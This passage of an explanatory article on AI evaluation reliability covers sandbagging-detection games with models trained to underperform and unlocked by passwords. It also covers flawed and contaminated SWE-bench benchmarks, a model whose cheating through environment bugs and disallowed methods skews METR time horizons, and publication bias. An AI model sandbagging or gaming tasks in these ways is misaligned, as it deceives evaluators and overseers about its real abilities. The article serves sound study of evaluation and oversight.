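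Both sandbagging models in the main game were versions of Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers also trained them directly to underperform, whereas a real sandbagging model might have to reason about when to do so. That reasoning could make the model easier to detect, or harder if it changed its behaviour in response to the investigation.

### Withdrawing two coding benchmarks

Slow progress on a benchmark also has more than one possible explanation. SWE-bench Verified has 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects, and a model solves one by changing the code so that it passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could mean that models were improving slowly or that the remaining problems were faulty.

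OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they found. The reviewers judged 59.4% of the problems faulty. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests required features that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other faults.

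These percentages apply only to the problems in the audit. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full benchmark. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%, which was close to the best score at the time. The audit was also likely to miss tests that accept wrong solutions, because o3 would usually have passed those problems.

Some models had also seen the answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5 had the answers, so a judge checked that it had not revealed too much in its questions. OpenAI published examples but not how often this happened, so the audit proves that contamination occurred but doesn't measure how much it raised scores.

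OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and, in a February article, recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. It had checked SWE-bench Pro for contamination, but the article describes no comparable audit of the benchmark's tests. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* retracted the recommendation.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 500 problems | 731 public problems |
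| Problems reviewed closely | 138 that o3 did not consistently solve | 286 flagged by an automatic filter |
| Reviewers | At least six engineers per problem | Coding agents with a researcher's final judgment; separately, five engineers per problem |
| Judged faulty | 82 | 200 by the agent review; 249 by the engineers |
| Share of the whole benchmark | At least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1%; OpenAI estimates about 30% |

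SWE-bench Pro, the replacement, had more known faults as a share of the whole benchmark. The headline figures of 59.4% and 30% make it look better because they have different denominators. The comparison is imprecise because OpenAI selected the problems differently for each benchmark. OpenAI also reported no close review of the 445 problems that the filter passed. Reviewing a random sample of them would have shown how many faults the filter missed.

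Faulty problems can raise a model's score as well as lower it. The engineers found that 9.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Pro had tests that missed part of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The best model passed 80.3% of all the problems, which it could not have done if the faulty 30% were all impossible.

Other organisations reached similar conclusions. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The research organisation Epoch AI labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

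### Three time horizons for one model

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) reported three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and considered none of them robust.

The estimates differ because the model often cheated, either by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using methods the task didn't allow. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same setup.

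| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each scoring rule has a problem. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with solutions it may not have been able to produce. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

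Under its standard rule, METR counts cheating as failure, so it could have published only the 11.3-hour figure. Readers then could not have known that another reasonable rule gives a figure six times as high. Fixing the bugs and rerunning the affected tasks would be better than choosing among the three rules.

METR still concluded that the model's abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models. It based this on the general trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, so the conclusion is less independent than METR's own measurement would have been.

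Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

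Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks extend the measurement range but don't settle how to score cheating.

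### How unpublished failures distort the record

Publication bias occurs when researchers publish successful tests more often than unsuccessful ones. Suppose 20 teams each test a different useless detector at the 5% level. On average, one detector will look good by chance, and there is a 64% probability that at least one will. If only the successful teams publish, readers will not see the failures.

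The published figures will also be too high. With 50 failing and 50 sound responses, a useless detector needs an AUROC of about 0.60 to pass a one-sided test, so every published AUROC for such a detector will be at least that high, though the true value is 0.50.

Suppose researchers test 100 detectors, of which ten work. Each working detector has an 80% chance of passing, and each useless one has a 5% chance. On average, eight working detectors and 4.5 useless ones will pass, so 36% of the published successes will be false. Readers can't calculate this share without knowing how many detectors failed. The failures will include about two working detectors, so a failed test doesn't prove that a detector is useless.

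### Where negative results appear, and why many do not

Researchers can publish a null result as a preprint, as the teams that missed their registered thresholds did, without persuading an editor that it is interesting. Two workshop series, *Insights from Negative Results in NLP* and *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, specialise in such findings. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asks reviewers to consider whether the evidence supports the claims, not whether the result is a major advance. Organisations also publish on their own websites, which is fast but usually involves no outside review.

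A convincing null result can take more work than a positive one, because the team has to rule out other explanations. The SWE-bench Pro audit required 1,430 reviews by engineers, five for each of 286 problems. A small team may prefer to spend that time on a method that works.

Companies also have commercial reasons not to publish negative results. A developer may not want to discredit a benchmark on which its models do well, and a company that sells evaluations may not want to reveal that those evaluations failed. OpenAI's withdrawals are useful partly because it had promoted both benchmarks.

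Outside evaluators may need permission to publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its report. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to this review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. If an evaluator with such an agreement publishes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that it found no problems.

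Publishing a detector's failures could also help someone evade it. But if nobody publishes them, developers may keep relying on a detector that doesn't work. Taylor and colleagues released their sandbagging models so that others could test new methods on them.

### One failed recipe

A null result applies to the version of a method that the team tested, and there may be many others. In the sandbagging game, the investigators trained models to stop refusing harmful requests, hoping this would also stop them from underperforming. The training did not improve any model's scores.

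The run was probably not faulty, because refusals fell almost to zero. The sandbagging models also had hidden abilities to find, which entering their passwords revealed. Taylor and colleagues later tried other training settings without success, so the settings are a less likely cause. But earlier studies had raised the scores of similar models with this kind of training, often using examples much closer to the test tasks. The failure is therefore evidence against the investigators' choice of examples, not against every form of the method.

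A supporter of a method can misuse this argument by blaming every failure on the details. The team can limit this by stating in advance which variations it will try and what it will conclude if they all fail.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is an optional way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. They can also show compliance by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later.

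Before the Code existed, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) argued that the EU was requiring evaluations without any standards for their quality. They proposed standards that included internal validity (whether a result is correct for the test setting), external validity (whether it holds in other settings) and reproducibility.

Appendix 3.2 of the Code addresses false null results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), developers that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out a model's abilities. These methods must minimise under-elicitation, where a test fails to bring out an ability, and deception by the model. They must also match the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way developers expect others to use it. Possible measures include giving the model more computing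 time, better tools or further training.

The sandbagging game suggests that this requirement will be hard to meet. Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires evaluations by independent outsiders, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Security Institute says in *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often receive. An outsider who can only exchange messages with a model is limited to the kinds of methods that did worst in the game.

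The article describes two exemptions from outside evaluation. One applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator, and the other when it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, partly through comparable benchmark results. The second exemption requires a claim of equivalence, so the lack of a significant difference between two scores would not be enough to support it. The developer would also need to justify the margin within which scores count as equivalent and show that the benchmark can detect a less safe model.
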